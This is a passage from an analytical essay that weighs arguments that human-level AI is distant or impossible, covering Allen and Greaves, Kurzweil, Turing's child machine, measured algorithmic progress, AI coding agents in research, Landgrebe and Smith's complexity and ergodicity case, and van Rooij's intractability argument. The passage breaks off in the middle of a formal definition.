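For steps 3 and 5 they relied on what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need increasingly specialized knowledge, and each discovery reveals more to explain. According to a passage that The Dish quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), understanding the structure of the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". Conceptual breakthroughs also arrive unpredictably and sometimes force researchers to reopen questions they thought were settled.

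Knowing that a brake slows progress is not enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose each level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before, and the first takes ten years. If scientists' capacity for work never grows, they finish the third level after 70 years and the fourth after 150. If the brake is equally strong but their capacity doubles every decade, because there are more of them and they have better instruments, they finish a level every ten years and reach the tenth within the century. To predict a date, Allen and Greaves would need to know how fast the work grows, how fast the capacity grows, and how many levels human-level AI requires. Their article gives none of these figures, which is why AI Impacts found its claims about the pace of research impossible to judge.

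The brake also does not operate in every field. Chemists had to learn the properties of dozens of elements separately until the periodic table put them in order. Brooks wrote that a physicist facing a complicated phenomenon can hope to find simple laws underneath, but a software engineer cannot, because people invented most of the complications. Allen and Greaves's case is strong if intelligence is like a payroll system, a collection of special mechanisms that researchers must work out one by one, but much weaker if a few general principles of learning account for most of intelligence.

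### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied the following week, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that technology improves exponentially, was not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. A gas as a whole is highly predictable even though the path of each molecule is not, and he thought the overall trend in technology was likewise predictable even though individual inventions were not. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

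The comparison with a gas is weak because a gas contains a huge number of molecules that do not respond to trends, whereas a handful of companies and governments decide how much to spend on chips. Kurzweil also cited mostly trends in the price and capacity of hardware, but Allen and Greaves had objected that better hardware does not supply the software.

Kurzweil had a better answer to Allen's suggestion that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. He replied that describing so many unique parts would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, while the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. Most of the brain's hundred trillion connections must therefore come from learning and from repeating a much smaller number of patterns. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers would have to write a hundred trillion separate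 instructions. But a short design can still take a long time to find, just as a safe with a ten-digit combination has ten billion possibilities to try.

Kurzweil's most important reply to the software premise, made almost in passing, was that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If that continued, Allen and Greaves's complexity brake could slow neuroscience without slowing AI to the same extent.

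The blogger thought Allen had the stronger argument. He relayed a warning against simulating networks of neurons and then vastly enlarging them, an approach he called a "dead end trap" that would waste many billions of dollars. Engineers have since built today's language models by spending many billions to enlarge networks of much cruder artificial neurons.

### Sixty workers for fifty years

Neither side in 2011 estimated how much work the software would take, but Alan Turing had done so sixty years earlier for a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He reckoned he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

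Sixty people working for fifty years put in 3,000 person-years. At a thousand digits a day each, they would write 1.095 billion digits if nobody took a day off. At 250 working days a year, they would need about 67 years to write a billion. Even so, the total is not forbidding, since a company with 3,000 programmers puts in that many person-years every year, although Brooks would have warned that a team so large spends much of its time keeping its members informed. But the estimate covers only the labour of writing the digits down and leaves out the work of finding out which digits to write, which nobody knew.

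Turing thought that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He proposed writing a program that imitated a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that programmers would have little to write. He didn't expect them to find a good child machine at the first attempt. They would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

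He also thought that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be very slow, because the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted to teach the machine through language as well. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments that the plan would work.

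### Building what nobody understands

Allen and Greaves wrote that the software for a singularity requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Within days, Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. His example was scanning, which faces all the difficulties of copying a brain. Turing's child machine is a better counterexample. Turing had already noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

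Engineers now build language models in roughly this way. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to each possible next word. The program then compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, uses calculus to work out which way to change each weight to improve the prediction, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or the fact that Paris is in France. In a later stage, engineers give the model tasks and strengthen whatever led to success, much like Turing's rewards. Training on text avoids much of the slowness he worried about, because every word provides a correction.

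GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At sixteen binary digits each, that makes 2.8 trillion digits, which would take one person about 7.7 million years to write at Turing's rate of a thousand a day. If human-level AI requires a program of that size, Allen and Greaves were right that nobody will ever write it by hand. But the code that people write to train such a model is tiny by comparison.

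People still have plenty to design. They choose the architecture, which is the pattern in which the weights combine to process text, and the procedure for adjusting the weights. They decide how to split text into pieces, which data to use, and how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more training. They also decide what counts as success, which is a form of the problem Brooks considered hardest, deciding exactly what to build. A team that wants a model to prove theorems can reward it whenever a proof-checking program accepts a proof. To train a model to run a school well, the team would first have to define what that means, then wait years to find out whether the model had done it. This may be one reason machines do better at clean tasks than at messy ones.

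So the premise that people must first understand cognition is false for proving theorems, as it was for chess. A defender of Allen and Greaves could adopt a weaker premise, that training will stall somewhere below human level and that only a theory of cognition will get researchers past that point. This may be true, but it is a prediction about machine learning, and the complexity of the brain is weak evidence for it. Engineers who cannot explain how a program works will also find it hard to say when it will fail, and a hospital may sensibly decline to use it, but that would delay the program's use more than its construction.

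### How quickly the methods improve

In 1986 nobody could say how fast AI methods were improving independently of hardware. Researchers now measure this as algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure it: the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given ability, and the rise over time in the ability achieved with a fixed amount of computation.

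A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the same study for a rate of about threefold a year. Doubling every two years, the pace that Brooks said software would never reach, would have produced a 45-fold gain over those eleven years. The estimate counts against the broader idea that hardware improves rapidly while software does not. It does not refute Brooks, who was writing about the productivity of programmers, not the efficiency of their programs.

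Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improved parts one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

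Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that one change, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, became more valuable as computing increased. The transformer is the architecture of nearly all current language models, while the LSTM is an older design that reads text strictly in sequence. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. For small models, they estimated that better methods produced a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

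Sceptics can cite these results in their favour. Two ideas produced most of the progress, and nobody can predict when the next one will come, which fits Allen and Greaves's account of irregular breakthroughs. A gain of less than a hundredfold in eleven years is also not so far from Brooks's limit of 45-fold. If the growth of computing slows, gains that depend on scale will slow too.

But that dependence also counts against the software-difficulty premise, which holds that faster hardware does not make the software problem easier. In these experiments, the same software idea produced a larger gain when the computing budget was larger. Even the reduced figure of 3,360-fold means that efficiency doubled about every eleven months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so efficiency and computing have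 been rising together. These are some of the rates that AI Impacts found missing from Allen and Greaves's article, but nobody knows how much more efficiency or computing human-level AI would take.

### Programs that write programs

Brooks assumed that people would keep writing the software. If machines do more of it, the supply of programming labour no longer depends on the number of programmers. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied about 100,000 developers who adopted successive AI coding tools between 2022 and 2026. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

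The gain shrank at each stage between writing code and delivering a product. According to a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), developers using agents that worked alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code, but submitted only 65% more sets of changes for review and made only 20% more releases. The economists estimated the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and the later human work at 0.25, which means that neither replaces the other well.

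A simple model shows how tight a limit that is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human reviewing, testing and distribution, each equal to 1 before AI. If the two matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

*Y* = (½*x*^−3 + ½*h*^−3)^(−1/3)

Raising the supply of code, *x*, from 1 to 2.8 raises output by only 24%. Even an infinite supply would raise output by 26%. If *x* rises to 2.8 and the amount of later work doubles, output rises to about 2.3 times its old level.

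Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in records of 300 million work events at 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Brooks would have predicted something close to this, because AI made code easier to write but people still had to decide whether it was the right code. An optimist can answer that reviewing and testing are cognitive work too, and that the bottleneck will last only as long as people have to do them. The releases of ordinary software companies are also an indirect guide to AI research, where one better training method may matter more than a thousand new apps.

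Evidence from inside an AI company is more to the point, and OpenAI published some in November 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a report on how much coding agents speed up its own research. The agents' estimated success rates, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), rose quickly over seven months:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
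|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used the research group METR's evaluations of public models and found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

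The success rates do not translate directly into faster research. OpenAI also reported that its research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, but as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they discovered. Brooks's formula gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If agents took over 46% of all the work and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast, before subtracting the time people spend checking results and repairing failures. A tenfold gain would still require agents to take over nine-tenths of the work.

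That nine-tenths would have to include much of what Brooks called essential, such as choosing which experiment to run and judging whether a surprising result is real. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says people are still central to AI development. A sceptic can fairly say that no one has yet automated the hardest part of the job. But the share of half-day tasks that agents finish by themselves doubled between March and October, so sceptics who argue that nobody will write the software by 2126 can no longer assume that the productivity of AI researchers is fixed.

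## Is the brain too complex to be matched by a machine?

Allen and Greaves thought that people would take too long to write the software for human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith think that no amount of time would be enough, because nobody can adequately model the system that makes people intelligent. If they are right, superhuman AI cannot be built within a century, however fast computers become.

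### The argument step by step

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set out their reasoning in numbered premises. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system, in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
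4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and human-level AI is impossible.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its premises, mainly step 2 (emulation is the only way) and step 4 (nobody can build the model).

Landgrebe and Smith say the model must be "synoptic and adequate". Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, takes this to mean that its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. Partial models do not qualify. Landgrebe and Smith accept that many partial models exist, including language models, which they consider models of mostly correct syntax.

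They contrast complex systems, such as the weather, with "logic systems", such as a pendulum clock. Explicit equations can capture how a logic system behaves. Simon lists the seven properties the book attributes to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time. Parts of different kinds interact in different ways, and several basic physical forces act on them at once. Averages do not predict the path the system takes. A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its surroundings alter what it can do, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

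Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that the book also describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If complex systems are defined this way, step 4 is automatically true, but calling the brain complex assumes what is in dispute. If the seven properties are the definition, the brain probably qualifies, although Simon points out that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. Landgrebe and Smith then need a separate argument that nobody can model a system with those properties.

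### Averages over time and averages over people

Their most formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over all cases. For a quantity *X* that varies with time *t*, this means that as the period *L* grows without limit,

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*]

The left side is the average along a single history and the right side is the average over all possible histories. In a bottle of still water at an even temperature, each molecule spends half its time in the top half of the bottle, and at any moment half the molecules are there. Landgrebe and Smith say that shaking or heating the bottle makes the molecules' behaviour non-ergodic.

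They borrow a clearer example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

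The gap grows quickly. If everyone starts with £100, the expected fortune after a hundred rounds is about £13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. Only about 14% of players finish ahead, and a few very large fortunes keep the average high.

Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, and a gambler who relies on the wrong average will go broke, yet the game is easy to model. Anyone with records of a few hundred rounds could work out the two factors and the odds, and then the probability of every possible fortune. The logarithm of wealth is even well behaved in the required sense, because its average change is −0.053 a round whether one follows a single player for a long time or averages over many players.

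Landgrebe and Smith seem to anticipate this, since they warn that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems". If they are right, the gamble only illustrates what "non-ergodic" means, and they still have to show that non-ergodic processes in the brain cannot be modelled.

### From the gamble to training data

They try to show it by way of machine learning. A training algorithm looks for a function *f* that makes the average error on *n* examples small:

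R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is an input, *yᵢ* is the correct output, and ℓ measures how far *f*'s output is from *yᵢ*. Engineers hope the error will stay small when people use the program. The standard theory guarantees this only if the training examples and the later inputs come from the same fixed distribution, so that the same kinds of cases occur equally often in both. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the later inputs will always include something the training data lacked. A small training error then gives "no guarantee as to future performance".

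The problem is real. A program that learned to manage a restaurant's bookings from ten years of records would have been poorly prepared for the spring of 2020. But this is a different problem from non-ergodicity, which can occur even when the odds never change. Suppose a box contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws one coin and tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads over time will be 90% or 10%, while the average over all the coins is 50%. A program could still identify the kind of coin after a dozen tosses, because each coin's odds stay the same.

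So Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that the world keeps producing new kinds of situation, which most people would grant. But machines may still succeed in those situations without a guarantee that they will. A child who learned to add with apples can add prices in a currency she has never seen, because the rule she learned still holds. People have no guarantee of success either, since no theorem shows that a surgeon will cope with an injury unlike any in her training.

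Landgrebe and Smith also predict, more boldly, that machines will fail whenever they encounter a sequence of tokens that did not occur in their training data. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models process. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Even if only a minute fraction of them make sense, trillions of words of training text can contain only a tiny share of those, so almost any long request to a language model is new. AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so those proofs cannot have been in the training data.

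A more charitable reading is that machines cannot cope with new *kinds* of situation. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith called DeepMind's Go program a stunning achievement but said its method suited only a narrow set of problems, in confined settings where rules determine everything. They could say the same of theorem-proving. On this reading, the relevant evidence is how machines perform at messy work, where they are still weak.

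### What neural networks can represent

People who think neural networks can match the brain often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function *F* whose inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. There is then a network *g* with a single hidden layer of artificial neurons such that, for every input *x* in the region,

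|*F*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε, where *g*(*x*) = *C*σ(*Ax* + *b*)

*A*, *b* and *C* contain the network's adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed curve that determines how strongly each neuron responds. The curve can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. It applies to inputs from a fixed region, whereas nature keeps changing what can happen. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that a complex system has one.

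They are right that the existence of a suitable network is not enough, and this alone prevents the theorem from proving that human-level AI is possible. Guerzhoy makes the same distinction between what a network can represent and what it can learn. The doubt that behaviour follows a stable function is less convincing. A waiter may greet the same customer warmly on Monday and coldly on Tuesday, but by Tuesday he remembers that she left no tip. A function that takes his whole history as its input can stay the same while his behaviour changes.

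Turing addressed a similar puzzle in 1950. The rules of a learning machine seem to change as it learns, yet a complete set of rules should cover everything it will ever do, whatever happens to it. He explained that learning changes only more limited rules, which hold for a while, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which sets out how ordinary laws are made and changed.

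### What a computer could simulate

Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. In the 1930s, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at the thesis that a simple idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, can carry out any calculation a person could do by following mechanical rules. In 1985, Deutsch extended this thesis from calculations to finite physical systems, in what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine could not simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced a universal quantum computer to do so.

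A defender of AI can then argue that the brain is a finite physical system, that physical laws govern how its state changes, and that a quantum computer could therefore simulate it. For an isolated quantum system, the rule for the change over a time *t* is

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/ħ)

where *H*, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energy of the parts and of their interactions, *i* is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. To apply the rule to a brain, somebody would have to write down *H* and the exact starting state. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can obtain either, and that a brain is never isolated anyway.

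They do not deny that a computer could simulate the brain's dynamics if someone knew them. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* states more generally that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can find the equations and starting conditions, or a good enough substitute.

This changes the kind of impossibility that Landgrebe and Smith are claiming. Their book distinguishes three kinds. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of nature, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They say they mean mainly the mathematical kind, which has nothing to do with shortcomings in data or in human brains. But if nobody can take the measurements, that is a shortcoming in data. In October 2026,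 they also wrote that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, which is a claim about a shortcoming in human brains. Both claims could be true, but neither describes a mathematical impossibility.

### Has anyone proved that no model is possible?

Rapaport says the claim that people "cannot" model complex systems could mean either that they have no method at present or that no method exists. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first.

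Rapaport compares the book's case with the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's work showed that no such program can exist, because assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. That result covers every program anyone will ever write. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, which surveys existing methods one by one and explains why each would fail.

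To rule out future methods, Landgrebe and Smith say that modelling the mind would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that the book names three types of logic that a computer can handle but omits several others, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's own university had studied for some forty years. The omission does little damage by itself, but it makes it harder to trust a survey that is supposed to be complete.

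Step 4 has better support than Rapaport allows, though, if it refers to predicting exactly what one particular system will do. In a chaotic system, small errors grow rapidly. Suppose the error in a weather forecast grows tenfold every five days. Each extra correct decimal place in the measurements then extends the forecast by only five days, so extending it by a year would take 73 extra decimal places, which better mathematics will not supply. If a brain is chaotic in the same way, nobody will ever predict what a given person will be thinking a year from now, even with better methods.

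### Does an intelligent machine need that model?

Simon distinguishes two meanings of "emulation". One is copying a particular system closely enough to predict what it will do, and the other is making a new system of the same type. In his example, meteorologists can build models that produce realistic hurricanes even if they cannot predict where a particular hurricane will reach land. Someone who hoped to live on as a computer program might need the first kind of emulation, but human-level AI needs only the second.

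Turing had made much the same point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict which answer the analyser would give when asked for the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

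This weakens the argument but, as Simon himself says, doesn't show that engineers can make a new system of the right type. They might still need an adequate model of some complex system along the way.

It is also not obvious that a machine has to resemble a brain to match it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process, or reproducing how it works, from simulating it, or getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs can sort the same list of names by quite different procedures.

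Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, since intoxication and brain disease impair it even when only some functions go wrong. This is good evidence about brains but weak evidence about other mechanisms. Water in the fuel makes a petrol engine run badly, for example, but an electric car needs no fuel. However, aircraft and sorting programs do narrow jobs, and nobody has yet shown that a machine unlike a brain can do everything people do. Step 2 is therefore unproven, so the argument does not establish its conclusion.

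Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an intelligent machine would have to cope with markets, conversations and families, which are complex systems like the brain. People cope with these systems, but a machine that runs on models will not if nobody can model them adequately.

Simon questions what it means to "cope" with the stock market or a hurricane. People don't do as well as someone with an adequate model would. They may get by with rough and often mistaken ideas, but a machine might too. The best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Rapaport goes further and argues that models are useful because they leave things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would never manage to fly.

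Landgrebe and Smith reply to Rapaport that perfection plays no part in their argument, and that nobody knows how to model even a foraging parrot's response to a new situation at any level of exactness. Their best reply to the question of coping is that a brain doesn't work by running a model. It is itself a complex system, produced by evolution, and can respond suitably to something new "without any preparation", whereas a computer has only the model that engineers or their training algorithms have given it. If so, the brain's ability to cope without a complete model of its surroundings would not show that a computer could do the same, because the brain has another way to cope that computers lack.

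If this is right, it explains why people might succeed where machines fail. But it also implies that a system can deal with an open world without an adequate model of it. The brain does so by physical processes, which a computer could follow if someone knew them, so the question is still whether anyone can capture enough of what those processes achieve. "Without any preparation" is also an overstatement, since evolution prepared the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a person then needs a long childhood before they can help much in a crisis.

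Simon doubts that computers lack the relevant kind of complexity. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and he thinks the resulting patterns arguably have all seven properties. A neural network's weights change during training, and where they settle can depend on where they started, so the process is non-ergodic and sometimes close to chaotic. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's essay on the book, quotes the book's reply to such cases, which is that anything a computer executes becomes a process of the logic system that is the computer itself. This is true of the hardware, but it does not explain why the behaviour a computer produces must fall short of human behaviour.

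Near the end of their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while the world keeps changing, which is close to the real issue. They are confident that the answer is no. They may be right, but this is a forecast about machine learning, and nothing they say about ergodicity proves it.

### A sympathetic reader

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024), a philosopher at the University of Bergen, accepts the whole argument. He thinks it shows Dreyfus was right to argue that a computer without a body, a childhood or a culture could not have general intelligence.

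One example he takes from the book is the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. Another example is the archaeon, a primitive single-celled organism with no nucleus. It contains more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules, and nobody has a mathematical model of the whole. Astral Codex Ten adds a roundworm with 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped all of its neural wiring but have not been able to model its behaviour.

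The examples of the worm and the archaeon should temper hopes of copying a brain cell by cell. The example of pauses in conversation is a weaker objection, because people judge how long to wait before speaking without using an equation, and they often get it wrong, especially abroad. A machine would be good enough if it misjudged pauses no more often than a tactful person does.

Fjelland disagrees only with the book's title. He thinks machines may come to rule the world in a looser sense without being generally intelligent, because people who rely on them lose skills they stop practising, such as navigating, reading long texts and writing. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer rejects the impossibility claim, saying that it rests on "strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer notes that people routinely build things they do not understand, so the complexity of intelligent machines may be a reason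 to doubt that anyone can prove them safe, rather than that anyone can build them.

### Turing's Wager

In 1950, Turing used the idea that a system's rules may be beyond discovery to answer an argument that people cannot be machines. The argument was that a machine follows a definite set of rules, but no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation, so people are not machines. Turing agreed that no such rules of conduct exist. For example, someone who stops at red lights and goes at green ones has no rule for a faulty signal that shows both. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe what their bodies do, such as squeaking when pinched. People might obey a complete set of these laws even if nobody has found it.

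A long and fruitless search also could not show that there was no such set. To demonstrate this, Turing described a program he had put on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the result for a number they had not yet tried, and suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time to allow.

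At two seconds a reply, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, covering fewer than two in every million of the roughly 10^16 possible inputs. Guessing the program is no easier. Even if each unit of storage held only one binary digit, there would be about 10^301 ways to fill the storage, and a computer that tested a trillion of them every second would get through about 3 × 10^22 in a thousand years.

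The passage is now called Turing's Wager. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) applies it to neuroscience. The brain takes in signals from tens of thousands of sensory receptors and processes them in far more complicated ways than Turing's program processed a number, so working out all its equations should take much longer. Researchers can now measure activity inside the brain, which helps, just as measuring the charges inside the Manchester computer would have narrowed down the possible programs. Supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations a second, but somebody still has to propose them, and hardly anyone has done so for abilities such as understanding language. Thwaites and colleagues conclude that a complete mathematical description of the brain is a very distant prospect but not impossible.

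This gives some support to the complexity premise, because a system can follow exact rules that nobody will discover from its behaviour in any useful length of time. If human-level AI required a complete list of the brain's equations, and finding them took a thousand years, superhuman AI could not be built within a century.

It supports the impossibility claim much less. The Manchester program did have rules, because Turing wrote them, so an observer who gave up after a thousand years and declared that there were none would have been wrong. Anyone who infers from the failure of existing mathematics that no adequate model of the mind exists could be making the same mistake.

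The Wager also doesn't rule out building a mind without discovering the rules of an existing one. A programmer who had never seen Turing's code could write another program that turned sixteen-figure numbers into unpredictable ones. Its replies would differ from the original's, but it would do the same kind of job. A few paragraphs after describing his program, Turing proposed building a child machine and teaching it, which does not require anyone to work out an adult's rules first.

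Training a language model on human writing differs from the task that Turing thought hopeless. Both involve learning from behaviour, but human behaviour is full of patterns, while the replies of Turing's program gave an observer none to use. Children learn a language from the people around them in a few years, without access to anyone's neurons and without being able to predict exactly what their parents will say next.

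## Is learning human-level intelligence from data intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that machines cannot reach human level by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the computation required grows too fast as situations become more complicated. They offer a theorem to support this, whereas Landgrebe and Smith have none for their claim of impossibility.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

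Computer scientists judge a method by how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed multiple of a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It is exponential if each unit added to *n* multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2^*n*. The table shows the difference for a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

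| Size of problem, *n* | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |
| 266 | 19 milliseconds | 4 × 10^63 years |

In the last row, the exponential method needs about 10^80 steps, which, according to the online lecture *What is Intelligence?*, is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster hardware hardly helps the exponential method, since a computer a thousand times faster can increase *n* by only ten in the same time. With the polynomial method, the same computer can handle problems ten times as large.

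A problem is tractable if some polynomial method solves it, and intractable if none does.

### Proving that a problem is hard

Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Suppose the host of a wedding with 200 guests wants to seat twelve people who all know each other at one table. Anyone can check a proposed table by asking about 66 pairs of guests, but there are about six billion billion possible tables. The class NP consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. The host's problem is NP-hard when the numbers of guests and seats can vary.

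To prove that a new problem is hard, mathematicians usually use a reduction, which turns any case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. For example, a program that finds groups of guests who are all strangers could also solve the host's problem. The host would take the list of who knows whom, swap every "knows" with "doesn't know", and run the program on the altered list. The twelve "strangers" it found would all know each other. Swapping the entries takes very little time, so a program that found strangers quickly on every list would also solve the host's problem quickly. Finding strangers is therefore NP-hard too.

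This reasoning requires a program that is fast on *every* list. A program that was fast only on lists from real weddings might not help the host, because the altered list describes a wedding where the guests know everyone except their own relatives and friends.

### The idealised engineer

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has advantages no real engineer has. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia can also use any machine-learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The paper assumes that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves in a human way must exist. The main restriction is that the finished program must fit in *K* bits of memory.

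Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* the set of those a person might show in situation *s*. The distribution *D* determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour comes up. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, Ingenia has to find, with probability at least δ(*n*), a program *A* that satisfies

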